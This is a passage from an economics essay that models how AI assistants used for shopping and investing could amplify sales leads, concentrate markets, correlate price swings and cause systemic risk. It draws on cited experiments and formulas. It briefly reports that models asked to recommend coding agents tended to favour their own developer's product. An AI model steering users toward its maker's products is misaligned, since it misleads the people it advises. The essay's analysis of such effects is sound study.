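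The loop does enlarge a real advantage. Suppose that with equal reviews, the assistant would choose A 20% more often than B. Reviews eventually build up in the same ratio as sales, which settles at the value of *r* where

*r = 1.2 × r^β*, or *r = 1.2^(1/(1 − β))*

Here β is the model's sensitivity to reviews. With GPT-4.1 (β = 0.74), A ends up selling twice as much as B. With Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.50), A sells 44% more, and with Claude Sonnet 4 (0.42), 37% more. So an assistant's slight initial preference can double a product's lead, but it doesn't have to create a monopoly.

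Allouah and colleagues didn't run this loop, and the calculation assumes that the assistant makes every purchase and that only reviews build up. Shops also tend to move bestsellers up the page and give them badges, and both changes make the assistant more likely to choose those products. Together with reviews, they might be enough to make the loop run away.

New products can take a long time to catch up with established ones. Extrapolating from the ACES estimates suggests that GPT-4.1 would choose a product with 10,000 reviews about 30 times as often as an identical new one with 100, and Claude Sonnet 4 about 7 times as often. These figures are rough because the experiment rarely changed review counts by that much, but a small seller might run out of money before then.

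### More variety for each person, less for everyone

Online shops had a similar loop long before AI agents, in recommendations such as "customers who bought this also bought". Recommenders that rely on past sales and ratings can't suggest a product with little history, however good it is, so they tend to favour what already sells. In *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (2009), Daniel Fleder and Kartik Hosanagar showed that such a system can lead each person to a wider range of products while total sales become more concentrated.

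A recommender can broaden what each person buys while concentrating total sales. Suppose four people each buy one book by a different local author. Each book has a quarter of the sales, and the Herfindahl index, a measure of concentration, is 0.25. A recommender then persuades all four to buy the same thriller as a second book. Everybody now reads two authors instead of one, but the thriller has half of all sales and the other books have an eighth each, so the index has risen to 0.31.

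Dokyun Lee and Hosanagar later tested this on a large North American retailer's website, in a randomised experiment published in 2019. Recommendations based on what other customers bought or viewed made total sales less diverse, though the range of products that individuals bought sometimes widened.

Unlike these systems, an AI assistant can judge whether a product suits a shopper by reading its description, without sales data. But the models tested in ACES still gave weight to review counts. If that persists, an assistant may introduce a shopper to brands they had never heard of while introducing millions of others to the same brands.

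### How cheap search could help small sellers

There is also good reason to expect the opposite. People get tired of searching, and a shopper who looks at only the first five results will buy one of those five. A small seller on page three never gets a chance with that shopper, but an assistant can read page three in seconds.

In a 2011 paper, Erik Brynjolfsson, Yu Hu and Duncan Simester compared a retailer's website with its paper catalogue, which offered the same products at the same prices. Sales on the website were less concentrated, which they attributed partly to easier searching. In Wadi and Ma's sessions, AI agents searched more widely than human shoppers. The agents were still less likely to open low-ranked listings, but the disadvantage was smaller than with people. Listings in the middle of the list were at the greatest disadvantage with the agents.

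A small seller needs an assistant to choose its product as well as find it. An assistant that reads 200 listings and then favours the one with the most reviews strengthens the bestseller's position, because it can find the bestseller wherever it is listed. Wide search helps most when the shopper wants something particular, such as a left-handed potato peeler, and few products qualify. When someone just wants "a good stapler", the choice depends on the model's own preferences, which seem to favour products that are already popular.

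Easier search should also put downward pressure on prices. Hadfield and Koh note that assistants can intensify competition if they search with less effort or know more about the products on offer. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) reports theoretical work finding that easier search can help buyers even after sellers respond, although better-informed search can soften competition. The benefit to shoppers therefore depends on how sellers respond as well as on how the assistants search.

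### Sellers learn to write for machines

Allouah and colleagues tested the simplest response, which was to rewrite a product's title. In each category, they randomly picked one product that had made any sales, gave GPT-4.1 its features and the sales figures for all eight products, and asked for a better title. The model was not allowed to invent features. They ran the same 200 shopping trips before and after the change.

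On average, the new title raised the product's market share by 2.7 percentage points when Claude Sonnet 4 was the buyer, 4.8 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 points with GPT-4.1. In three-quarters of the 24 combinations of product and buyer, the change was too small to distinguish from chance, but some of the others were much larger than average. A desk pad gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1, but only 5.3 with Claude Sonnet 4, after its title was rearranged to put "Large" and "Non-Slip Waterproof" near the front.

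These gains came when one seller rewrote its title and the other seven did not. If all eight rewrote their titles, much of the advantage would presumably cancel out, as it does when every company hires someone to improve its search ranking. The sellers would still have the expense of rewriting, and would have to do it again after each model update.

Sellers' simple tricks may also work better on AI models than on people. *AI Agents are Sensitive to Nudges* (2025), from the same MIT group, reports that weak cues that barely affect people have larger effects on models, pushing them towards good choices as well as bad ones. Some newer reasoning models come closer to human levels of sensitivity, but not reliably.

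Sometimes the company that makes the assistant is also the seller. Latent Space found that models asked to recommend a coding agent tended to favour their own developer's product, though some of OpenAI's models recommended Claude. Index funds have no real equivalent, since a fund company can't give its own shares extra weight in the S&P 500.

### When the platform adapts too

A marketplace like Amazon decides which products appear at the top of the page, and sellers pay to be there. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulated what happens when the marketplace and its sellers both learn what influences an AI buyer. The buyer was a formula with biases taken from ACES and other experiments, because using a real model for so many purchases would have cost too much.

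The six sellers ranged from good to poor. Each chose how much to tailor its descriptions to the buyer and how much to pay for a prominent position. The platform chose how much weight to give quality and payment when ranking products, and which products got badges. The sellers and the platform learned by trial and error over 20,000 rounds, without communicating. Affonso measured the benefit to shoppers as the quality of what they got minus its price.

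| Who adapts | Change in shoppers' benefit |
|---|---|
| Sellers only | +9.6% |
| Platform only | −27.0% |
| Both | −37.1% |

Sellers did no harm by tuning their descriptions as long as the platform ranked products by quality. The best sellers had the highest profit margins and could spend the most on tuning, so a well-tuned listing was usually a good product. When the platform learned to rank by payment, sellers of poor products could buy the top position and use tuned descriptions to win sales. The worst seller's share of purchases rose from 5.5% to 18.6%.

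Affonso calls this vertical tacit collusion. Competition law usually depends on finding some kind of agreement between companies, but the platform and the sellers profit from the same weakness without one.

I would trust the direction of these results more than their size. The buyer's preference for the top of the page produced most of the harm, 29.4% by itself, and Wadi and Ma's results suggest that more reasoning weakens that preference. The simulation also has a single platform, so a shopper who keeps getting bad products can't go elsewhere. In a separate test with fixed ranking rules, sellers' tuning helped shoppers even when payment counted for two-thirds of the ranking, and became very harmful only when payment alone determined the ranking. Real shops are unlikely to have such a sharp threshold.

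### Who keeps the savings

Huang and Xiao studied what happens when assistants save people money and sellers try to get it back. They simulated a car rental market in which language models played the renters, the assistants and six rental companies. The companies charged about $70 a day, less than their costs, and made up the difference with two fees. Renters could avoid a refuelling fee by filling the tank themselves, and a charge for a pre-selected add-on by cancelling it online before a deadline hidden in the contract.

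Half of the renters received an assistant that could cancel the add-on once the renter had approved its plan. Renters with an assistant cancelled in time on 97% of rentals, compared with 36% for those without one. The assistants also made sure that a car got booked, while unassisted renters often ran out of time and had to pay $120 for taxis.

When the companies' behaviour was held fixed, people with assistants spent $13.70 less per day. When the companies could adapt, the saving fell to $8.70. The companies raised the daily rate by $4.40 and cut the fees, and these changes recovered about half of the fee income they had lost. Of the remaining saving, $5.00 came from cheaper bills and $3.70 from not missing a booking. Sellers can eliminate the first part by changing their prices, but they have little reason to prevent the second.

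Economists have worried that assistants would raise costs for people without them, who face the higher daily rate and still pay the fees. Huang and Xiao forecast an extra $3.60 a day using a simpler simulation without language models. In the full simulation, the extra cost was $0.38, plus or minus $0.94, so it could easily be zero. The companies had cut their fees for people without assistants too.

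This result may not carry over to real renters, because the simulated ones read the fine print on 83% of days and real shoppers almost never read it. When Huang and Xiao replaced the simulated renters with simpler ones that didn't read contracts, the companies kept their fees, and people without assistants paid about $5.60 more a day, though that estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance. The fees also depended on which language model ran the companies, with one family of models keeping them and another mostly dropping them.

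There is a little evidence that the savings exist. Huang and Xiao cite a randomised trial in an online marketplace by Benjamin Lu and colleagues, in which a tool that showed shoppers the full price up front removed most of the overpayment caused by fees added late in the purchase. The trial measured the tool's effect on its users, so it can't show how sellers would have reacted if millions of people had used it.

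Sellers can also take the cruder approach of keeping assistants out. When a rental company in the simulation accepted cancellations only by phone, people with assistants canceled in time on at most 13% of rentals.

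## How the number of assistants and their similarity change the swings

When Google's update changed which office lamp Gemini chose most often, it affected only shoppers who use Gemini. If people are spread across several assistants, one company's update reaches fewer of them. But if the assistants tend to change their advice together, the number of assistants matters much less.

### Adding up the assistants

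The following calculation is an illustration with made-up inputs, not a published result. Suppose AI assistants decide how to invest a share *q* of the money in a company's stock, and assistant *i* handles a fraction *sᵢ* of that money. Now and then its advice changes, and its users as a group want to hold *Xᵢ* percent more of the stock, or less. These changes average zero and have a standard deviation of σ. The correlation between any two assistants' changes is ρ, which is 0 if the changes are unrelated and 1 if they always match. Total demand for the stock then changes by

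*D = q(s₁X₁ + s₂X₂ + …)*

The variance of a sum is the variance of each part, plus an extra term for every pair of parts that move together. Assistant *i* contributes *sᵢ²σ²*, and each pair contributes *2sᵢsⱼρσ²*. The squared shares add up to the Herfindahl index, *H*. Since the shares themselves add up to 1, the products from all the pairs add up to 1 − *H*. So

*Var(D) = q²σ²[H + (1 − H)ρ]*

The typical price move is the square root of this times the price multiplier.

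Suppose *q* is 0.3, σ is 10% and the multiplier is 2, which is within the range of estimates for lasting purchases of a single stock. With only one assistant, a typical shift in its advice changes total demand by 3% and the price by 6%. The table shows the typical price move in other cases.

| Who decides | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One assistant | 6.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
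| Three equal assistants | 3.5% | 4.4% | 5.1% | 6.0% |
| Ten equal assistants | 1.9% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 6.0% |
| A million separate people | 0.006% | 3.3% | 4.6% | 6.0% |

If the million people choose independently, their changes of mind almost cancel out. Three assistants that always change together move the price as much as one would. When assistants tend to change together, adding more of them reduces the swings only slightly. With a ρ of 0.6, going from three assistants to ten cuts the typical move from 5.1% to 4.8%, while keeping three and lowering ρ to 0.3 cuts it from 5.1% to 4.4%.

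The 0.006% figure understates the swings caused by human investors, because people follow the same news and chase the same trends. Even a ρ of 0.05 between them would raise it to 1.3%. People who decide for themselves may also change their holdings by much more than 10% at a time.

σ describes the average change across all of an assistant's users, so random variation between answers does not reduce it. Reusens and colleagues note that raising a model's "temperature", a setting that makes its answers more random, can make its choices more varied. But suppose an update raises the chance that a model recommends a stock from 10% to 11%. A million users who each get a randomly varied answer will still buy about 10% more of it between them.

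### How many assistants people really use

The leading assistants' market shares depend heavily on whether one counts people, visits or sessions. By the end of May 2026, 46.4% of users were on ChatGPT, 27.7% on Gemini and 10.3% on Claude, according to Sensor Tower figures that Fortune (2026) reported in June. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) cites estimates of web visits to the seven largest chatbots, and EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) cites estimates of web and app sessions on six. The table converts each set of shares into a Herfindahl index and uses it in the same example.

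| What is counted | ChatGPT's share | *H* | Price move if ρ = 0 | Price move if ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users, May 2026 | 46.4% | 0.3 | 3.3% | 5.1% |
| Web visits, October 2026 | 56.6% | 0.4 | 3.8% | 5.2% |
| Web and app sessions, September 2026 | over 81% | at least 0.66 | 4.9% | 5.6% |

The market looks like three equal assistants when measured by users, but is closer to a single one when measured by sessions, probably because ChatGPT's users open it more often. The formula is based on money, which neither measure counts. The shares also differ among business customers, where Anthropic holds about a third of the market, OpenAI 25% and Google about 20%, according to a survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic.

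Most people seem to stick to one assistant. Fortune (2026) reports data from the analytics firm Apptopia showing that one in five AI users has more than one app. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) found that 44% of American adults ever use ChatGPT, 24% Gemini and 17% Microsoft's Copilot. The percentages for all the chatbots add up to 116%, so some people must use more than one. Someone who asks two assistants and averages their advice is less exposed to a change in either.

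Counting brands probably overstates how much assistants differ, because several products can run on the same model. For example, the wealth-management assistant in Baldinger's study used ChatGPT and Gemini.

The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra analysed this market in 2024 and saw fierce competition among the leading developers, but also reasons to expect more concentration later. Training a leading model has a high upfront cost, and the cost per customer falls as the number of customers grows. So far, users have moved between large companies more than towards small ones. Gemini took most of the web traffic share that ChatGPT lost, according to Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026). Sensor Tower (2026) found that ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini accounted for nearly 90% of the time people spent in assistant apps in early 2026.

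### How often different models make the same mistake

Evidence on ρ is harder to find. Researchers have mostly measured whether models make the same errors, since two good models will agree on correct answers anyway. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on the same 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on another set of questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing.

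If two models sometimes err for a shared reason and otherwise guess separately, the shared reason would account for about 40% of their joint errors in the first set and 34% in the second.

Using models from different companies helps only a little. In the set of 71, two models from the same company agreed on errors about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. Two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average models. Among the 349, however, a shared company or architecture mattered more than accuracy. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company has announced a connection between them. Customers who switch to the most accurate assistants may therefore be switching to the most similar ones.

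Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured the correlation directly by asking 15 open-weight models to judge whether claims were true. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.25. When the researchers also read the models' judgements from their internal activity, the correlation was 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 between families. They also cite a finding that a panel of nine leading models used as judges carried only about as much information as two independent judges, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.44 under the formula for equal assistants.

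Zhang found a much higher correlation, 0.96, between the errors of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on stock calls, but it comes from days when nearly every call was Buy. The ρ of 0.6 in the example is a guess between these results.

None of these studies measured the formula's ρ, the correlation between *changes* in advice. Two assistants could both recommend Nvidia all year and drop it six months apart, so their advice would look alike but affect the price at different times. They could also recommend quite different stocks but both tell people to sell after the same news.

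Updates seem to cause changes of the first kind. Search Engine Land (2026) reports that in a single month late in 2025, ChatGPT's referrals to the websites it tracked fell from 448,412 to 213,345, while referrals from other assistants held steady. The article attributes the fall to a change in the model, though it gives no direct proof. Referrals recovered the next month. Referrals aren't purchases, but a fall of more than half suggests that the 10% assumed for σ could be far too low for some updates.

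Having several assistants reduces the swings a good deal if their updates are unrelated, as the ρ = 0 columns show. But news reaches every assistant at about the same time, so ρ is probably much higher for changes caused by news, and having several assistants then reduces the swings only a little.

### When everyone uses the same judge

When many decision-makers use the same algorithm, computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture. The best-known model of it, published by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan in 2021, has firms choosing between job applicants. Each firm may gain by switching from its own judgement to a more accurate shared algorithm, but if all of them switch, they can end up with worse hires overall than before.

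A simplified example shows why accuracy isn't enough. Suppose an algorithm wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants. If five firms use it, all five reject the same 10%. If each firm instead has its own recruiter, who wrongly rejects 20% of good applicants independently of the others, only 0.03% of good applicants are rejected by all five firms, even though each recruiter is less accurate than the algorithm.

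Kim and colleagues simulated the case in between, where firms use different models. Each firm had the same job to fill and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. If all 20 used the same model, 75% would get none, because every firm would interview the same people. When each firm used a model picked at random from those in the study, about 20% got none, which is much lower than with a single shared model but much higher than with random rankings.

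Monoculture also has benefits. Kim and colleagues describe an argument by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg that applicants can be better off on average, because about the same number of people get jobs and those the algorithm likes receive several offers and can take the one they prefer.

For a company selling staplers, the assistants correspond to the firms. If one assistant never recommends its stapler, the company can still sell through the others, as long as they judge staplers differently. The formula for price swings does not measure the sales lost when every assistant ignores a product, because sales can then stay steady at zero.

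### Why the number of index providers hardly matters

S&P 500 index funds from Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street hold nearly the same shares in the same proportions. Their ρ in the formula is close to 1, so prices would be almost the same whether savers used one of these companies or all three. Splitting up the largest of them would change who votes at shareholder meetings but hardly change what the funds buy.

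Such similarity would be alarming among assistants that often changed their choices. Index funds hardly ever change theirs, apart from small trades when a company joins or leaves the index. Their σ is close to zero, so the swings from their own choices stay small however closely those choices are correlated. Demand from index funds changes mainly when savers put money in or take it out.

AI assistants could be much less similar to each other than index funds are and still cause larger swings. The number of assistants and how much they differ matter only if their advice varies over time.

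### When a price fall causes the next one

The formula covers only one round of trading. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) models a market where one round leads to another. Suppose many AI systems share an error that makes them too pessimistic about a company, so their users sell and the price falls. The lower price hurts the company itself, for example because lenders charge it higher interest. The AI systems then respond to the lower price and the company's worse prospects by recommending selling again.

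If each round is a fraction *r* of the one before, the total is 1 + *r* + *r*² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − *r*). With an *r* of 0.25, the final loss is a third larger than the first round. Meng and Chen's formula for *r* is

*r = φρβ / λ′(φ)*

| Symbol | Meaning | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ | Share of institutions using AI to invest | 0.70 | How much more alike institutions' portfolios have become |
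| ρ | How much of the AI systems' error is shared | 0.60 | How much less AI users' returns differ from one another than other investors' |
| β | Part of a pricing error that passes into the company's real value | 0.28 | How slowly gaps between prices and estimates of value close |
| λ′ | Price impact, or how far an order moves the price | 0.34 to 0.78 | Worked backwards here from the published range for *r* |

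The prime on λ′ is part of the name and doesn't mean a derivative. The ρ in this model is a different quantity from the ρ in the earlier formula. If the shared and separate parts of the error are equally large, the correlation between two systems' errors in Meng and Chen's equations is ρ², or 0.36, which happens to be close to what the studies of model errors found.

Meng and Chen use these values to get an *r* between 0.15 and 0.35 and a multiplier between 1.18 and 1.54, meaning that the worst losses would be 18% to 54% larger than without AI. Nobody has observed any of the inputs directly. The estimate of β, for instance, can't separate damage done by wrong prices from investors slowly learning what a company is worth. If wrong prices do no damage, β and *r* are both zero, and shared errors would make prices noisier but would not be amplified.

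Risk grows faster than adoption in this model. If λ′ stays at 0.47 and 35% of institutions use AI, *r* is 0.125 and the extra loss is 14%. Doubling adoption to 70% doubles *r* to 0.25 but more than doubles the extra loss, to 33%, because each round of selling is larger and later rounds build on earlier ones.

Meng and Chen also argue that λ′ falls as more institutions adopt AI, because dealers can partly predict what many similar traders will do. Since λ′ is in the denominator, *r* then rises even faster. This step is hard to accept because a lower price impact means that each order moves the price less, which should weaken the feedback. The paper describes the change as a loss of market depth, but a market where orders move prices less is a deeper one. The argument for a curve is therefore safer if it relies only on 1/(1 − *r*).

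The figure of 70% for φ is also doubtful. Meng and Chen measured how similar large institutions' portfolios were, using their quarterly 13F filings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between two portfolios rose from 0.089 in 2013–16 to 0.100 in 2017–22, and it reached 0.131 during the Covid-19 crisis. But almost all of this rise came before ChatGPT existed, while index investing was growing and a few large technology companies were taking up more of everybody's portfolio. The paper controls for index-tracking, and Meng and Chen call their causal evidence suggestive. In their simulation, adoption levelled off at about 40%. With that figure and the same λ′, the multiplier would be only 1.10 to 1.25.

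In the simulations, lowering ρ from 0.7 to 0.3 reduced the multiplier from 1.52 to 1.08, but a rule capping ρ at 0.5 helped only modestly. Limiting how far institutions could rely on AI reduced volatility by 26%, more than any other single rule. Slowing down trading made the worst outcomes worse, because the fast AI traders withdrew and the slower ones couldn't replace them. In the model, people who rely on AI also lose the skill to judge companies themselves, so moving away from AI takes more than 15 simulated years, compared with about eight for the original shift toward it.

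### Identical agents competing for the same thing

Investors who all want the same stock push up its price, but when agents all want the same server or appointment, some of them get nothing. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari gave 16 copies of one model a job each and a choice of two servers. In each round, one server could process six jobs and the other could process two.

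When agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna could see a shared count of the previous round's requests, they moved together between the two servers. All 16 chose the larger server, which processed six jobs. The ten rejected agents then all switched to the smaller server, which processed two, and the remaining eight all went back to the larger one. This happened in all 12 groups. When the count was hidden, rejected agents mostly tried the larger server again, and the jobs finished sooner.

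In a harder test, the larger server had failed and recovered, but the official status report was out of date. Nine agents still had jobs to finish, and the two servers could process eight in total. Copies of Claude Haiku 5.5 learned that the larger server was working again, and all nine chose it, so only six jobs finished. An agent that expected the other eight to go there would have had a two-in-three chance of finishing its job by joining them, but would have been certain to finish it on the smaller server.

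Ezaki and colleagues then gave each agent a number without saying what it was for. With OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, agents with different numbers spread out over the servers and finished more jobs than agents with the same number. Each server's overall popularity barely changed. The different numbers made the agents act less alike without changing what each one tended to prefer, which is the same as lowering only ρ.

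### When one agent for everybody works better

However, separate agents can do worse than a single agent when resources are shared, as *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) found. The paper compared one agent that served every user with teams in which each user had their own agent and the agents could message one another. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

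| What people share | One agent for everyone | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|
| An overnight computing budget | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for adding code before a deadline | 92% | 81% |
| Appointments at a full clinic | 84% | 71% |

In a fourth setting, groups ordered food or booked a trip together, and one user had a particular request, such as only a side dish. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents.

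The causes differed between settings. When researchers shared a computing budget, nobody took charge of deciding whose work mattered most. As teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents grew from four to sixteen, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the group orders, the request was nearly always sent to the agent that placed the order, but about half the time that agent had ordered before the message arrived.

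Adding procedures often fixed these problems. In the clinic, the separate agents' success rose from 71% to 95% when they were instructed to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from other callers. The single agent's success rate was 84%. Of the group orders that had failed, 73% succeeded when the agent was blocked from ordering until it had read its messages, compared with 46% when the orders were rerun without that change.

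Paliskara and colleagues' single agent did better because it could weigh everyone's requests against one another. An assistant with no competitors wouldn't have that advantage if it answered each user in a separate conversation, as chatbots do now. Its users would be in the same position as the 16 identical agents. A company that combined its users' orders could match buyers with sellers and spread the remaining trades over several days, which would reduce the price swings. But a wrong decision would affect all of its users.

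## Which index-fund findings carry over to AI assistants

Index funds ignore prices, buy shares that are in nearly fixed supply, hold companies in proportion to their size, and rarely change their holdings. Each effect economists have found depends on at least one of these features. Buying stocks from an assistant's list has some of them, but letting an assistant choose a stapler has very few.

### A formula for assistants that react to prices

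The 11% fall in the stock market's elasticity came from investors whose elasticity had dropped to zero. An AI assistant could have any elasticity. Let κ be the elasticity of delegated money divided by the elasticity the same people had when they chose for themselves. (This κ is unrelated to the one in two earlier formulas.) Index funds have a κ of 0, and an assistant that reacts to prices exactly as its users did has a κ of 1.

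The equation that Haddad and colleagues used for index funds extends easily to this case. Everybody starts with an elasticity of *E₀*. A share *q* of the money then moves to assistants with an elasticity of *κE₀*, while the other investors keep responding to the market as before. The market's elasticity is the average of the two groups:

*E = qκE₀ + (1 − q)[(1 + χ)E₀ − χE]*

Collecting the terms in *E* gives

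*E = E₀[1 + q(κ − 1) / (1 + (1 − q)χ)]*

With a κ of 0 this is the index-fund formula again. The table uses a *q* of 0.3 and the estimated χ of 3.

| κ | What the assistants do | Market elasticity (was 1) | Each other investor's elasticity (was 1) | Price multiplier (was 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Buy more after the price rises | 0.81 | 1.58 | 3.1 |
| 0 | Ignore the price | 0.90 | 1.29 | 2.8 |
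| 1 | React as their users did | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.5 |
| 2 | React twice as strongly | 1.10 | 0.71 | 2.3 |

So mass delegation could make the stock market less elastic if κ is below 1, or more elastic if κ is above 1. Other investors' response shrinks the change in either direction to about a third of what simple averaging would give. If *q* is 3%, which may be high for today, a κ of 0 or 2 changes the market's elasticity by less than 1%.

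The formula assumes that assistants don't adjust to how closely others watch prices. If they traded more aggressively when others stopped watching, the 10% fall in the second row would be about 7.5%.

In shops, χ is close to zero, as with the apple shoppers. The formula then becomes *E = E₀[1 + q(κ − 1)]*, and delegating 30% of purchases lowers the elasticity by the full 30% if κ is 0 and raises it by the full 30% if κ is 2. This mostly affects profit margins. By a textbook rule, a seller whose customers have an elasticity of 2 earns most by charging twice its cost. If the elasticity rises to 2.6, the best price falls to about 1.6 times its cost.

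### How strongly assistants react to prices in shops

Kim, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Seeing Like a Shopper*, showed three recent models pictures of shelves with 12 products and asked them to choose a product. When the prompt didn't mention money, prices had almost no effect on the choice, although the models read the price tags almost perfectly. When the prompt described a shopper on a tight budget, the price elasticity was 2.3 for Qwen3.8-Flash, 2.7 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 5.6 for GPT-6 Luna.

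The average of 1,851 published estimates for human buyers is 2.6. Dividing by that average gives a κ of about 0 for shoppers who say nothing about money, and 0.9 to 2.2 for those who mention a tight budget. The second range is probably too high, because people on tight budgets are likely to be more price-sensitive than average anyway.

Allouah and colleagues didn't mention a budget either, but they found elasticities of 1.6 to 2.2, which would be a κ of 0.6 to 0.8. Their prompt asked the model to explain its criteria and how each product did on them, which may have led it to consider price. They also used older models.

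The choice of model matters as much as the wording. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 models choose between real New York hotels in 3,600 tasks. Five small models nearly always chose whichever hotel was listed first. The others differed widely in how strongly price affected their choices. Suppose a model is equally likely to choose either of two hotels, and one of them raises its price by 10%. By Kireyev's estimates, GPT-5.4 would then choose that hotel 34% of the time, and Qwen3 30B-A3B 49% of the time. On identical tasks, the average booking cost $247 a night with GPT-5.4 and $393 with Phi-4 Mini.

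Many of the models also chose to pay far more for quality than people seem to. At a room rate of $250, their choices implied that an extra point on a ten-point review scale was worth $68 to $1,071 a night, while studies of human guests give figures between zero and about $61. Kireyev did not collect human choices on the same tasks, and the dollar amounts depend heavily on the prompt. Asking Phi-4 Mini to reason before answering cut its figure from $1,020 to $147.

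*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides the best direct comparison with people. In it, 17 models and 30 people chose between the same 50 pairs of products. For 13 of the models, being the cheaper product raised the chance of selection by 15 to 34 percentage points. For people, the increase was 9 points, which could be chance. This suggests a κ above 1, but two other results complicate that interpretation.

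Ratings often mattered more than price. The higher-rated product gained 81 points with OpenAI's o4 Mini and only 5 with people, so a seller with a slightly worse rating might not win the sale by cutting its price. The models also reacted much more to which product was cheaper than to how much cheaper it was. Even doubling the usual price difference, so that one product cost twice as much as the other, had only a modest effect. Such an assistant's elasticity is high when prices are nearly equal and low when they are far apart, so no single κ describes it.

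### How strongly they react to share prices

Part of the answer for stocks follows from the form of the advice. Suppose an assistant tells a saver to keep 19% of a portfolio in one company, and the share price rises 1%. The portfolio grows by 0.19%, so the saver should now have 0.19% more dollars in that company. Because each share costs 1% more, the saver needs about 0.8% fewer shares, an elasticity of 0.8. That is twice the common estimate of 0.4 for a typical stock, so κ would be 2. If the true market figure is nearer 1, as some critics of that estimate argue, κ would be about 0.8.

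This works only if savers keep rebalancing to 19%, as target-date funds do with their mix of stocks and bonds. GPT-5.2's advice mostly covered where to put new savings, not what to do with existing holdings. A saver who buys on that advice and never sells has an elasticity close to zero, like an index fund.

Assistants that trade actively are harder to assess. In the simulated market that Ross and colleagues built, language-model traders received an estimate of what the asset was worth and bought when the price was below it. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite ordered about 1.5 more shares for every dollar of mispricing, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 1.15. Gemini, which reacted more strongly, kept prices closer to the true value. But these traders replaced random traders who ignored value, so the comparison is weak evidence of how they would do against real active investors, who also have to work out that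 value themselves.

Two papers adapted a classic experiment in which human traders tend to produce bubbles even though they can calculate the asset's value. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) found that AI traders kept the price near that value, with only slight bubbles. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) tested 14 models and did find bubbles. Its asset paid 0.7 a period on average and the interest rate was 5%, so the asset was worth 0.7/0.05, or 14.

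Ouyang and Sui's traders had habits that push κ in opposite directions. They tended to sell shares that had risen and keep those that had fallen, which works against price rises. They also expected recent price rises to continue, and acted on their forecasts more consistently than human investors usually do. Bubbles were smaller when prompts discouraged such habits and larger when prompts encouraged them. A financial company could therefore change its assistant's κ by rewriting a paragraph of instructions.

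In Xiaoxue He's study of how ChatGPT outages affected real trading, retail investors traded against overnight price changes nearly six times as strongly when ChatGPT was offline. This suggests that κ is below 1, but the study covers a few hours of trading, and ChatGPT was only one influence on those investors. The existing evidence doesn't settle whether κ for stocks is above or below 1.

### When sellers can make more

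Suppose assistants' advice raises demand for a company's shares by 10%. If the elasticity is 0.5 and the company issues no new shares, the price must rise 20% before existing owners will sell enough of them.

Now suppose demand for a coffee machine rises 10%. Its buyers have an elasticity of 1.5, and manufacturers produce 3% more for every 1% that the price rises. The price rise *p*, in percent, has to bring demand and supply back together:

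*10 − 1.5p = 3p*

The price rises only 2.2%, and output rises 6.7%. So the finding that purchases move share prices by more than the amount bought doesn't carry over to most goods.

Favouritism in shopping affects sales and profits instead, and profits can change a lot. Suppose a company sells 100 machines at $100 each. Each machine costs $60 to make, and the company has $3,000 of fixed costs, so it earns $1,000. If an assistant's preference brings 10 more sales at the same price, sales rise 10% and profit rises 40%, to $1,400.

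Assistants can make a company dominant more directly than index funds can. When index money raises a share price, the company gains only if it issues shares or otherwise uses its high valuation. But a company receives money directly when an assistant's users buy from it, and can spend that money on advertising or better products.

Some goods lie in between. A hotel can't add rooms for tonight, so a 10% rise in demand with the same elasticity of 1.5 would raise room prices by 6.7%. The supply of shares isn't perfectly fixed either, since companies issue more when their price is high, but issuing shares takes much longer than making another coffee machine.

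### Short lists cannot be neutral

When savers move from active funds to an index fund that holds the whole market, prices can stay where they are, because the index fund buys what the active funds sell. To see how far an assistant departs from this, suppose a company makes up a fraction *m* of the market and a fraction *w* of the portfolio that an assistant recommends. If a share *q* of all the money in the market switches from market proportions to that portfolio, demand for the company's shares changes by

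*q(w/m − 1)*

A whole-market index fund holds each company at its market weight (*w* = *m*), so switching money into the fund doesn't change demand for the company's shares. An S&P 500 fund holds each of its companies at about 1.23 times its market weight, so if 3% of the money switches, demand rises by 0.7% of the company's shares.

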